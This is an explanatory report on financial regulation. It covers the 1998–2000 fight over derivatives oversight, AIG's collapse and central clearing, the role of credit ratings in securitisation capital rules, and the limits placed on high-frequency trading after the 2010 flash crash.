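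In *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*, Summers added an economic case against regulation. He told senators that business was starting to move abroad, though his evidence was mostly what firms had told the Treasury, such as a report that one software company had chosen Britain. He also argued that the parties to these contracts were largely financial institutions able to protect themselves against fraud and failing counterparties, that most already had a supervisor, and that the price of something as plentiful as foreign currency would be hard to manipulate. Summers therefore thought that "proponents of such regulation must bear the burden of demonstrating that need".

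Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, answered these points in *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998). Her staff had looked for signs of disruption and found none, and she did not believe a market worth trillions was so fragile that questions could damage it. Congress had given the CFTC power to grant exemptions partly so it could respond to later developments. Government auditors had already listed 360 cases of losses by derivatives users, more than half of which reportedly involved concerns about how dealers had sold the contracts. She warned that if the proposed law passed and a crisis followed, the CFTC could not respond.

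Born also quoted one of her opponents, Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve. He had observed that the market had grown in a period of exceptional prosperity and small losses, and that nobody would know how vulnerable it was "until we have it really tested". This undermines Summers's burden of proof. When a market has existed only in good years, its supervisor can't use past losses to show that it needs rules, and the lack of losses is weak evidence that it doesn't need them.

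Born's case also had a gap. Most of her examples involved customers who had bought unsuitable products, and she did not predict that one seller of protection might be unable to pay all its buyers. Rules against selling unsuitable products might have done little about AIG. The CFTC's questions about capital and reporting were more relevant, but nobody can know what rules they would have led to.

In October 1998 Congress barred the CFTC from making new rules on swaps for about six months. By then Russia had defaulted on its debt, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had nearly collapsed because of its derivatives and borrowing. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2000, a senator recalled that these events and the CFTC's plans had led Congress to ask for a study from the President's Working Group, made up of the heads of the four agencies.

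The result was *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. All four members signed it, a few months after Born had left the CFTC. They recommended excluding swaps between financial institutions from the futures law, according to American Banker's *Capital Briefs Regulators Would Leave OTC Derivatives Alone*. The U.S. Treasury's *President's Working Group on Financial Markets Releases Over-the-Counter Derivatives Report* presented the plan as a way to provide legal certainty and reduce risk to the whole financial system.

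Congress largely adopted the plan in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000. The Act excluded most swaps between large or sophisticated parties from CFTC oversight and left the SEC with little power over swaps on securities beyond pursuing fraud. It also overrode state gambling laws that might have voided swaps. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* noted a fear at the time that unregulated derivatives markets might destabilize the global financial system. Bank supervisors still examined banks' swaps, but the Act left no one with a clear duty to ask how much protection a non-bank seller had sold.

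### Clearing the backlog, 2005–06

Supervisors fixed one serious problem, a backlog of unconfirmed trades, without new legislation. Dealers agreed trades in seconds but often confirmed them by fax, and the paperwork fell behind as volumes grew. Hedge funds made the backlog worse by transferring their side of a contract to another firm without telling the original dealer, so the dealer might not know who owed it money. By September 2005 the 14 largest dealers had more than 150,000 unconfirmed trades, and over 60% of them were more than 30 days old.

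That month the New York Fed called the 14 firms and their other supervisors, from the United States and abroad, to a meeting. The dealers agreed to targets for reducing the backlog and regularly sent in figures on their progress. They also stopped accepting transfers without consent. After a year they had cut the number of unconfirmed trades by 70% and the number older than 30 days by 85%. The share of trades they confirmed electronically had doubled, to more than 80%.

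The conditions were unusually good. A handful of firms handled most of the trades, the backlog was easy to count, and every dealer would gain if the others cleared theirs too. The work also led to a central electronic register of trades, which proved useful when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Contracts on Lehman's debt were rumoured to total as much as $400 billion. The register showed $72 billion, and firms paid only $5.2 billion after offsetting what they owed one another.

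But a confirmed trade can still be disastrous. The supervisors had checked whether both sides agreed on the terms, but not whether the seller could pay, and AIG was not among the 14 dealers.

### How AIG failed

AIG sold its protection through a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, which was neither an insurer nor a US bank. State supervisors oversaw AIG's insurance companies, but in 2000 New York's insurance department had advised that a swap was not insurance if it paid out whether or not the buyer had suffered a loss. Sellers therefore did not have to hold the reserves required of insurers. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a small federal agency for savings banks, supervised the whole group because AIG owned a savings bank. The agency could examine Financial Products but did not set a capital requirement for the group.

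At the end of 2007, Financial Products had sold protection on $527 billion of top layers like BISTRO's. About $379 billion of this was for banks, mainly in Europe, that wanted to hold less capital. AIG wrote much of it through a French banking subsidiary because protection from a bank qualified for the 20% weight. US banks had less to gain because their loans still counted in full towards a leverage limit, which most European banks did not have. Another $70 billion covered company debt. The remaining $78 billion covered pools built largely from mortgage securities, and caused most of the damage.

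A letter of credit costs the issuer nothing until the customer fails to pay. Many of AIG's contracts on the mortgage pools, however, required it to hand over collateral when the market value of the insured securities fell, even if every payment on them had arrived on time. AIG typically owed no collateral for the first few points of a fall, but that allowance shrank if a rating agency downgraded AIG itself.

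Suppose AIG insures $1 billion of a top tranche for an annual fee of 0.12%, or $1.2 million. If the tranche's market price then falls by 20%, AIG must hand over $200 million in cash, ignoring the allowance. That equals 167 years of fees. AIG will get the money back if the price recovers, but it must raise the cash within days.

Goldman Sachs made the first large demand, for $1.8 billion, in July 2007. Goldman and AIG argued about prices for months, because the securities hardly traded and had no independent price. By mid-September 2008 AIG had handed over roughly $19 billion to its counterparties. On 15 September, the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the rating agencies downgraded AIG, which triggered demands for billions more. AIG had paid out very little for actual defaults, but it was about to run out of cash.

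Securities lending, like the swaps, drained cash from AIG. Its life insurers had lent securities to other firms in return for cash and had invested much of that cash in mortgage securities. When the borrowers returned the securities and asked for their cash back, AIG could not sell the mortgage securities without heavy losses. State insurance supervisors were responsible for the life insurers, so the gap in oversight of Financial Products explains only part of the failure.

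On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, and the government took a stake of almost 80%. Government commitments later peaked at about $182 billion. A company financed mainly by the New York Fed bought mortgage pools with a face value of $62 billion from AIG's counterparties. Together with the collateral they already held, the counterparties were paid the full $62 billion. By the end of 2012 AIG had repaid the support, and the government reported a gain of $22.7 billion.

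Despite this gain, some of AIG's mortgage investments suffered permanent losses, and prices recovered partly because governments and central banks propped up the whole system. The gain therefore does not prove that the protection was sound and that AIG's only problem was an unlucky shortage of cash. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, put AIG among the firms with the greatest losses. It found that these firms had believed their own models and kept exposure to the tranches they considered least risky.

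An official of the Office of Thrift Supervision told the Senate in 2009 that, with hindsight, the agency should have made AIG stop selling the swaps before the company did so itself in December 2005. Bank capital rules might have saved AIG, depending on the rate applied. US banks normally needed capital equal to 8% of the protection they sold on company loans, which would have meant about $42 billion for AIG's $527 billion of exposure. That would probably have made the business unprofitable, and AIG would have done much less of it. But US banks could apply a rate of 1.6% to top layers they kept, which would have required only about $8 billion, less than half the collateral AIG had already handed over. Capital also need not be in cash, so a firm can have plenty of it and still be unable to meet a demand for payment by the end of the week.

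### Central clearing and reporting since 2010

In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed that standard derivatives should go through clearing houses and that firms should report all derivatives to central registers. Congress put both requirements into US law in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which also repealed most of the exclusion it had passed in 2000. Born had already told Congress in 1998 that the London Clearing House wanted to clear swaps but that the CFTC's exemption did not allow it.

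A clearing house becomes the seller to every buyer and the buyer to every seller. If bank A owes bank B $100 million and B owes bank C the same amount, the clearing house can cancel B's position, so A and C lose nothing if B fails. Both sides of each trade deposit initial margin, which is meant to cover losses while the clearing house closes out a failed member's contracts. They also settle gains and losses every day. If these payments don't cover the losses, the clearing house draws on a fund to which all members contribute. A seller in AIG's position would have had to put up money from the first day, and would probably have noticed much earlier how expensive the business could be.

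Since March 2013, US dealers have had to clear the most common swaps on indices of companies. Clearing houses handled 17% of credit default swaps by notional amount in mid-2011 and 55% at the end of 2017, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Over the decade to 2017, the market shrank from $61 trillion to $9.4 trillion. Clearing explains only part of this decline. Firms had also cancelled large numbers of offsetting contracts, and demand for complex mortgage products had collapsed.

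AIG's contracts would not have qualified for clearing, because a clearing house needs a reliable daily price and AIG had insured custom-made pools that hardly anyone traded. A separate set of rules, phased in from 2016, addresses this case more directly by making large firms exchange margin on contracts they do not clear.

Clearing also has a drawback, because it turns the risk that somebody will default into a need for cash at short notice, which is the problem AIG faced. When the pandemic hit markets in March 2020, clearing houses' initial margin requirements rose by about $300 billion within weeks, just as everybody wanted to hold on to cash. Clearing houses are also large single points of failure. In 2018 one Norwegian electricity trader defaulted at Nasdaq's clearing house in Sweden, and the loss used up more than €100 million of the other members' money. No large clearing house for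 credit default swaps has failed, but that record is also short.

Reporting has been slower to produce benefits. In March 2021 the investment firm Archegos collapsed after using swaps to build huge positions in a few shares through several banks, none of which could see what it held with the others. The banks lost more than $10 billion. Congress had ordered the reporting of such swaps in 2010, but the SEC's requirement did not take effect until that November. The reports help only if someone adds up a firm's positions across all its banks and acts on the total.

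### What the letter-of-credit comparison left out

The comparison was right about the loan, because a seller of protection does bear the borrower's default risk and should hold capital for it. The tests for incomplete protection were also sensible. As of July 2026, the FDIC capital rule still covers guarantees and credit derivatives in the same provisions.

The comparison with letters of credit was a poor guide to how much cash a seller of swaps might need. An issuer of letters of credit has to watch whether the borrowers are paying, while a seller of swaps with collateral terms also has to watch the market's view of their credit and of its own. The OCC had noticed that collateral could matter, but a swap with collateral terms got the same capital charge as a letter of credit for the same borrower and amount.

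The comparison with letters of credit didn't help supervisors predict volume either. Banks issue letters of credit to support real business, so the amount of that business limits how many they issue. But people can buy a credit default swap without having lent anything. When the car-parts maker Delphi went bankrupt in 2005, the swaps on its debt covered roughly ten times the amount of its bonds. And because letters of credit came mostly from banks, the comparison gave supervisors no reason to look for large sellers of swaps outside banking.

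The Federal Reserve came close to describing this problem two and a half years after the first guidance. Its *Supervisory Guidance Regarding Counterparty Credit Risk Management* (1999), written after the troubles of Long-Term Capital Management, observed that banks often manage new products with tools from older businesses and come to rely too heavily on some of them, such as collateral. It added that this may do little harm while volumes are low but can cause serious failures once the business passes "a critical mass". In 1996 the OCC and the FDIC had both promised to refine their guidance as the market developed, but neither named a market size at which it would check whether a swap still behaved like a letter of credit.

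## Why did credit ratings replace loss history in securitisation?

The top layers of mortgage pools that AIG insured had the highest credit rating, AAA. A credit rating is a rating agency's opinion of how likely a borrower or a security is to pay in full. The three large agencies (Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch) could check their opinions of companies against decades of defaults, but they had no comparable record for layers of mortgage pools. US bank supervisors nevertheless tied capital requirements to these ratings in 2001, after considering and dropping a method based on past losses.

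### How tranches turn risky loans into safe claims

Suppose a pool holds two $1 loans, each with a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The seller divides the pool into two $1 claims. The junior claim takes the first dollar of losses, so it fails if either loan defaults. The senior claim fails only if both default.

If the loans default independently, the senior claim fails with probability 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, and the junior claim fails with probability 19%. If the loans always default together, each claim fails with probability 10%, and neither is safer than a single loan. The expected loss on the whole pool is 20 cents in both cases. So even someone who knew the average default rate exactly couldn't tell from it whether the senior claim was ten times safer than a single loan or no safer.

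A seller can repeat the process with the junior claims. In an example from *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009), two junior claims from separate two-loan pools go into a new pool, which the seller divides in the same way. Each junior claim fails with probability 19%. If the pools are independent, the new senior claim fails with probability 0.19 × 0.19, or about 3.6%, so it is much safer than the original loans. But if the same events hit both pools, it fails with probability 19% and is almost twice as risky as the loans.

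Collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, are tranched claims on a pool of debt. By Moody's count, CDOs built from other securitised products grew from 2.6% of the total in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

Coval and colleagues also simulated pools of a more realistic size. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds, gave each bond a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and assumed that half the money would be recovered after a default. In each pool, a middle tranche took losses between 6% and 12%, and a senior tranche took the rest. They then put the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and cut it at the same two points. Ratings depended on the simulated chance of a loss:

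| Five-year default rate of the bonds | Senior tranche of an original pool | Middle tranche of the new pool |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% | AAA | BBB range |
| 10% | A range | Below the rating scale |
| 12.5% | BBB range | Below the rating scale |

In the simulation, a security backed by loans and one backed by other such securities would both be rated AAA at a default rate of 5%. At 10%, the first loses about 0.01% of its expected payoff and the second loses half. The same error in estimating the default rate can therefore do far more damage to repackaged securities. The simulation's assumption that defaults in different loan pools were unrelated even made these securities look safer than they would be in practice.

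### Filling in the missing correlation

To rate a tranche, an agency needed the default correlation, the tendency of borrowers to default together. Agencies usually modelled this with the Gaussian copula, which is built like the model Pluto and Tasche used for portfolios with few defaults. In both models, a loan defaults if its score falls below a cut-off, and a single number sets how strongly the scores are linked.

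For the two loans above, the senior claim has a 1% chance of failing if the link is zero, 1.7% if it is 0.2, 3.2% if it is 0.5, and 10% if it is one. These differences are large on a rating scale. In the corporate default records Fitch used, all ten investment-grade ratings had default rates between 0.02% and 0.75% a year.

In 2000 David Li, who worked at RiskMetrics, a firm spun off from J.P. Morgan, published the version of the model for credit that dealers later adopted. It was convenient because a dealer could use one correlation number for a pool of a hundred borrowers. Coval and colleagues note that all three agencies' standard tools for rating CDOs used some form of it.

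The copula requires an estimate of the correlation, however, and securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to people who fell below normal credit standards) had hardly ever defaulted, which left little data for one. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's relied on trends from roughly the previous twenty years, when house prices had been rising and few borrowers had fallen behind. Moody's had no model designed for subprime pools until late 2006, by which time it had rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities.

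Those twenty years included some falls in house prices, such as in Texas in the 1980s and California in the early 1990s. Because these falls were regional, they encouraged analysts to think that a pool with loans from many states was well protected. But the record contained no large nationwide fall, which would make loans in different states default together.

A longer and more varied record would have helped, though perhaps not enough. Horel, Saita and their co-authors (2008) studied US companies from 1979 to 2004, a period with several recessions, and found that companies defaulted together more often than the measurable conditions they shared could explain. At the confidence levels agencies used to rate CDOs, standard methods understated extreme losses by a factor of about ten. If the usual assumptions were that far off for companies, which had 25 years of good data, there was little reason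 to trust them for subprime mortgages.

### How ratings entered the capital rules

In the 1990s, US supervisors' capital rules often ignored the order in which tranches took losses, so a bank could need as much capital for a very safe tranche as for a risky one. In a joint proposal with the other bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve (1997) suggested using credit ratings to tell them apart, and set out some alternatives for tranches that did not trade.

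One alternative was a "historical loss approach", in which a bank would use past losses on loans comparable to those in the pool to project the distribution of losses over the pool's life. It would then add a set number of standard deviations, perhaps five, to the expected loss. If the bank's tranche would survive losses of that size, the bank would qualify for a lower capital requirement. If not, it would have to hold capital as if it owned that tranche and every tranche senior to it. The supervisors asked how many years of data the projection needed, and suggested that a bank without enough data might have to meet the higher requirement.

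As another alternative, the supervisors drew up a table, based on public information and discussions with rating agencies, of how much protection a tranche should have beneath it to count as equivalent to an A rating. Ordinary 30-year mortgages needed 1.6% of the pool. The supervisors would multiply this by three for borrowers with poor credit, by four for loans above 80% of the home's value, and by two if the borrower had not fully documented income and assets. A pool in which every loan had all three weaknesses would need 38.4%. In 2006 a subprime pool typically had only about 20% beneath its AAA tranche. This comparison overstates the gap because few pools consisted entirely of such weak loans, but the table at least accounted for the way weaknesses compound each other.

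In 2000 the supervisors dropped both alternatives. The Federal Reserve (2000) reported that commenters had raised many concerns and that the supervisors agreed "better alternatives exist". It defended ratings as relatively objective, widely used and relied on by investors. Convenience probably mattered too, because a loss-based method would have been slow and open to dispute for each new type of pool, whereas a new security usually had a rating on the day it was sold.

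The final rule took effect in January 2002. In *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2001), the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and Office of Thrift Supervision set these risk weights for securitised products:

| Rating | Risk weight | Capital per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA or AA | 20% | $1.60 |
| A | 50% | $4 |
| BBB | 100% | $8 |
| BB | 200% | $16 |

In an example from the 1997 proposal, a bank's capital requirement for a $97 million AAA tranche of a mortgage pool would fall from $3.88 million to $1.55 million. The table also rewarded repackaging, because a bank could cut its requirement from $8 million to $1.6 million by selling $100 million of BBB mortgage securities and buying $100 million of AAA claims on a pool of similar BBB securities. In the simulation by Coval and colleagues, such claims could collapse after a modest error.

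Several commenters had warned that ratings were not designed for setting bank capital, and that the firm selling the securities paid for the rating. The supervisors replied that investors relied on ratings, and that this reliance disciplined the agencies. The reply was partly circular, since many investors relied on ratings because their own rules used ratings to restrict what they could buy. Rating structured products was also lucrative for the agencies, providing 44% of Moody's revenue in 2006, compared with 32% from corporate bonds.

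The supervisors sensibly kept the power to override a rating they thought inappropriate. But to use it on a whole class of securities, they needed their own view of how mortgages would perform in a bad year. The historical loss approach would have required banks to produce estimates of this kind and examiners to review them.

Even an accurate rating would have been incomplete for a bank supervisor. Coval and colleagues point out that a rating measures how likely a security is to pay, but not the economic conditions in which it would fail. Pooling loans removes much of the risk from individual borrowers' bad luck, so a senior tranche fails mainly in a severe downturn. AAA company bonds and AAA tranches could have the same default probability, but the tranches would tend to fail together, when banks most needed their capital.

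Basel II extended the use of ratings internationally in 2004. Banks that modelled their own loan risks could apply a risk weight as low as 7% to the safest senior tranches, which meant holding 56 cents of capital per $100. The same four US supervisors adopted their version in *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (December 2007). The mortgage crisis had already begun by then, so Basel II can't explain the holdings that US banks had built up under the 2001 rule.

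### How the ratings turned out

In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs made from asset-backed securities, including 14% of those it had first rated AAA, according to Coval and colleagues. Of 30 AAA tranches in such CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 were downgraded to "junk" (below investment grade). US Senate investigators reported in 2011 that more than 90% of the AAA ratings on subprime securities from 2006 and 2007 had been downgraded to junk.

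A downgraded security does not necessarily lose money, though, and eventual losses depended heavily on whether a security was backed by loans or by other securities. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig followed US mortgage securities to 2013 and found that losses on those first rated AAA averaged only 2.3%, and less than 1% for subprime securities with that rating. Larry Cordell and colleagues at the Philadelphia Fed studied CDOs made largely from mortgage securities and estimated that write-downs would reach about 65% of the amount issued. This is roughly the pattern in the simulation. Losses would probably have been higher without government support for the economy.

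### Default models and changes in lending

The models also underestimated how many borrowers would default, so an error in the correlation is only part of the explanation. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) tested whether securitisation itself had made old data misleading. They fitted a default model to subprime loans made in 1997–2000, when lenders securitised about 35% of such loans. Its inputs were the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, the interest rate, the type of loan and the level of documentation. They then used the model to predict defaults within two years on loans made in 2001–2006, when lenders securitised about 70%.

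Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted, even though national house prices had not yet fallen below their level of two years earlier. As a check, Rajan and colleagues used the earliest loans to predict defaults on poorly documented loans made in 1999 and 2000. The average error was close to zero, so the model worked while lenders still kept most of their loans.

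Rajan and colleagues traced the failure to information that never appears in a loan file. A lender who keeps a loan has a reason to find out whether the applicant's job is secure or an appraisal is inflated. A buyer of securitised loans can't verify this information and pays only for the recorded figures, so the lender stops collecting it. Interest rates fit this account, since credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. In the journal version, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) added that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported measures even when unreported ones were worse. A borrower in 1998 and a borrower in 2006 with the same credit score were therefore not equally risky.

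The competing explanation is that house prices fell further than anyone had allowed for. Some economists argue that once prices fell, defaults rose about as much as existing research implied. Rajan and colleagues tested this by refitting the model each year and then also giving it the actual change in house prices over the next two years, which no forecaster could have known. The remaining errors, in percentage points, were:

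| Year of loan | Model fitted on 1997–2000 | Refitted each year | Refitted, with later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

House prices thus account for well over half of the refitted model's error on the 2006 loans, but not all of it. The rest need not come from securitisation, since default models have also failed in periods when private firms securitised very few mortgages. The safest conclusion is that lending had changed in ways the data did not record, and that falling prices then greatly increased the resulting losses. Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on undocumented loans by about 60% in November 2007, after most of the damage was done.

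### What the SEC found at the agencies

For most of this period, nobody supervised the rating agencies, even though bank capital requirements depended on their ratings. The SEC decided which agencies' ratings counted under federal rules, but had little power to examine how the agencies worked until Congress passed a law in 2006. The SEC began examining the three large agencies in August 2007 and published its findings in July 2008.

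None of the three rating agencies had specific, comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage securities and CDOs, according to The Global Treasurer's *SEC Finds Shortcomings in Credit Rating Agencies' Practices* (2008). *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS* reported that two had not hired enough staff to match the growth in CDO deals, and that internal documents showed two had issued ratings while questions about a deal were still open. Employees with key roles in the rating process could also take part in fee discussions, according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Finds Credit Rating Conflicts and Shortcomings* (2008).

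One analyst wrote in a message that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would still rate it", and thought the agency's model captured only half of the deal's risk. The SEC's chairman cautioned that connecting any single message to a particular bad rating would take more evidence. The SEC did find shortcomings at every firm it examined, but better procedures and staffing would not have produced a record of subprime defaults in a national downturn. An honest, well-staffed agency could have made the same large error about correlation, though it might have noticed sooner that the loans were getting worse.

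### Supervisors with the power to act

Supervisors did not need to know the default correlation to ask whether borrowers could repay. In 1994 Congress gave the Federal Reserve authority to ban unfair or deceptive mortgage lending by any lender, including firms that no bank supervisor examined. The Fed used this authority narrowly in 2001, when it extended existing protections to more high-cost loans. Its staff thought the change might extend coverage to up to 38% of subprime loans. But the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that lenders adjusted their rates and fees to stay below the new thresholds, and that by late 2005 the protections covered about 1% of subprime loans.

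Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman until 2006, preferred to have authorities pursue fraud case by case, and feared that broad rules would cut off credit to sound borrowers. The concern was reasonable, since subprime loans had helped many people buy homes who could not otherwise have done so. But subprime lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, while the quality of the loans fell. The Fed did not require lenders to verify income and check ability to repay on higher-priced mortgages until July 2008, when subprime lending had almost stopped.

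The federal supervisors had acted a little earlier on unusual mortgages, including loans on which borrowers at first paid only interest, or even less. On a $300,000 loan over 30 years at 7%, the full monthly payment is $1,996. A borrower whose starting payment is calculated at 1% pays only $965, and the unpaid interest is added to the debt. In guidance proposed in December 2005 and completed in October 2006, supervisors told banks to check that borrowers could afford the full payment. This was a good test and required no forecast of house prices, but it came near the end of the boom. The guidance applied directly only to federally supervised lenders, though many states then adopted it for others. Supervisors did not issue a separate statement on the most common subprime loans, whose low starting rates typically expired after two years, until mid-2007.

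The Bank of Spain acted on off-balance-sheet vehicles before the losses came. In the early 2000s many large banks elsewhere set up these vehicles to buy long-term securities with short-term borrowing, and often promised to lend to a vehicle if its investors left. From 2004, US supervisors counted only 10% of most such promises lasting up to a year, so a $100 million promise typically needed at most $800,000 of capital. The Bank of Spain let its banks set up these vehicles only if they held as much capital as they would for assets on their own books. This removed the capital saving, and Spanish banks largely stayed out of the business. Citigroup, by contrast, had to take seven vehicles with $49 billion of assets onto its balance sheet in late 2007.

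The Spanish rule kept banks out of a dangerous new product because the supervisor asked who would bear the losses, which was easier to answer than how large they would be. The rule did not limit ordinary loans to builders and property developers, which were familiar and had a long loss history, and Spanish savings banks made dangerously large amounts of them. Spain also made banks build up reserves in good years, but these proved far too small when property prices collapsed. In 2012 the government requested European help for its banks and drew about €41 billion.

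### Repairs, and the recent moves to relax them

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. US bank supervisors replaced them with a formula that uses the capital charge on the underlying loans, the tranche's position and the share of loans in serious trouble. If a tranche of a mortgage pool has 20% of the pool beneath it and no loans are in trouble, its risk weight is 20%, the minimum. If 30% of the loans are seriously late or in foreclosure, the weight rises to about 109%, and the capital required per $100 rises from $1.60 to about $8.70. The formula responds to trouble without waiting for a rating agency to downgrade the tranche, but it doesn't anticipate trouble. A pool of weak new loans starts with none counted as in trouble. The Basel Committee kept ratings as one of several permitted methods, and European banks still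 use them.

The Act also introduced risk retention, which requires a firm that securitises loans to keep at least 5% of the credit risk. This is meant to restore the motive for careful lending that Rajan and colleagues thought securitisation had removed. The strength of that motive depends on which 5% the firm keeps. Suppose a $100 million pool loses $3 million. A firm that kept 5% of every tranche would lose $150,000, while a firm that kept the first $5 million of losses would lose the full $3 million. The rules allow either. US regulators also exempted mortgages that meet basic standards on affordability and loan terms, and most new home loans qualify. In 2018 a court freed many managers of corporate-loan CDOs from the requirement.

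European authorities adopted a similar 5% rule and then added detailed duties for investors and sellers. They now think some of this went too far. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed simpler checks for investors, less reporting and lower capital requirements. For senior tranches of deals that meet the strictest conditions, the minimum risk weight would fall from 10% to as little as 5%, which would cut the minimum capital per $100 from 80 cents to as little as 40. The member states agreed their position that December, leaving the final text to be negotiated with the European Parliament. UK authorities have also proposed lighter checks and disclosure rules.

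The case for easing the rules rests partly on loss history. EU officials say the default rate of top-rated European mortgage securities in the financial crisis was about 0.1%, and that rules written in response to American subprime lending penalise much safer loans. This history is better evidence than the US agencies had in 2006, because it includes a deep recession and large falls in house prices in Spain and Ireland. But interest rates also fell sharply after 2008, which reduced payments for the many European borrowers with variable-rate loans. When rates rose in 2022 and 2023, unemployment stayed low. The record therefore contains little evidence about a downturn in which borrowers lose their jobs while their payments are rising.

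## How was high-frequency trading limited after it had spread?

High-frequency trading grew out of changes the SEC made for other reasons. No authority ever decided to allow it, whereas bank supervisors did decide to tie capital requirements to credit ratings. In 1998 the SEC made it easier for electronic trading systems to compete with exchanges. In 2001 it required exchanges to quote shares in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar, which reduced what a dealer could earn on each trade and favoured firms that could trade in huge numbers at low cost. From 2007 the SEC barred trading venues from filling an order at a worse price than another venue was showing, but the rule protected only quotes that a computer could accept immediately.

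The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), which had relied on people on a trading floor, had to automate. Between January 2005 and October 2009, its average time to fill a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7 seconds, and its share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79% to 25%. By then, high-frequency traders probably accounted for at least half of US share trading. Trading had also become cheaper for most investors. In January 2010, the SEC asked the public whether this new market needed different rules. The comment period ended about two weeks before the market crashed.

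### The crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling on 6 May because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. According to the joint report by SEC and CFTC staff, its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sales went through.

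Trading volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb. If traders exchange 30,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 2,700 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass the same contracts back and forth and volume doubles, the program sells 5,400, even though no new buyer has arrived. Something like this happened just before prices reached their low. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

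By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders in the E-mini market had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trades for five seconds, though people could still place and cancel orders. Prices steadied when trading resumed. The pause probably gave buyers time to return, though one recovery can't prove it. The main indices, already down about 4% that day, had lost another 5–6% within minutes. They regained most of that sudden loss by about 3:08.

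The disorder in individual shares lasted longer. Many firms' systems had automatically stopped trading, and sell orders were filled at placeholder quotes that dealers had never expected anyone to use. Some shares traded at a penny. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to the Associated Press. They chose the cut-off, 60% away from the earlier price, only after the event. A person who had bought at 59% below that price kept the shares, while one who had bought at 61% below had the purchase cancelled, perhaps after reselling the shares. This uncertainty gives buyers a reason to stay out of a falling market.

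### Why the explanation took five months

The supervisors had no single record of orders across all the places where shares traded. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) said staff had analysed data on more than 19 billion shares for a preliminary report, but called the report's six working hypotheses "not very illuminating". The preliminary report came out twelve days after the crash and the full one on 1 October, according to a joint statement by Schapiro and Gensler (2010), who chaired the two agencies.

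The full report put most weight on the large sale in an already nervous market. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) stressed in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". The futures exchange defended the seller, pointing out that more than half of the order was filled after the low, while prices were rising. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the seller's program had only posted offers and waited for buyers. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the seller's trades and found that about half the orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available. They also suggested that the usual link between the futures and a large S&P 500 fund had broken down.

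High-frequency traders' E-mini holdings moved with the price in the same way during the crash as on the three previous days, according to *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. Many people suspected that these traders had behaved abnormally. The researchers used records of every trade to identify 16 very active accounts that bought and sold all day but held little, and compared changes in those accounts' holdings with changes in price, second by second. For slower dealers, the relationship between holdings and price did change during the crash.

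Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and that adding the slower dealers kept the total below 6,000. An order for 75,000 was far beyond their normal capacity. They bought at first, then sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as prices fell further. A supervisor watching these accounts for unusual behaviour would therefore have found little. Their capacity was visible in the exchange's data beforehand, but nobody was comparing it with the size of the orders that might arrive. (The study covers only the futures, not the shares that traded at absurd prices.)

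In 2015 US prosecutors added another possible cause. They charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. The 2010 report had not mentioned him. He pleaded guilty in 2016. His program had run for much of 6 May, but he switched it off a few minutes before prices reached their low, and economists disagree about how much it contributed to the crash.

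### Halts and price bands

According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the agency approved trading halts for individual shares on a trial basis in June 2010, before there was an agreed explanation for the flash crash that May. If a large company's share price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in that share stopped for five minutes. But the halt began only after someone had traded at a bad price, so a single mistaken trade could stop trading in a share whose market was working normally.

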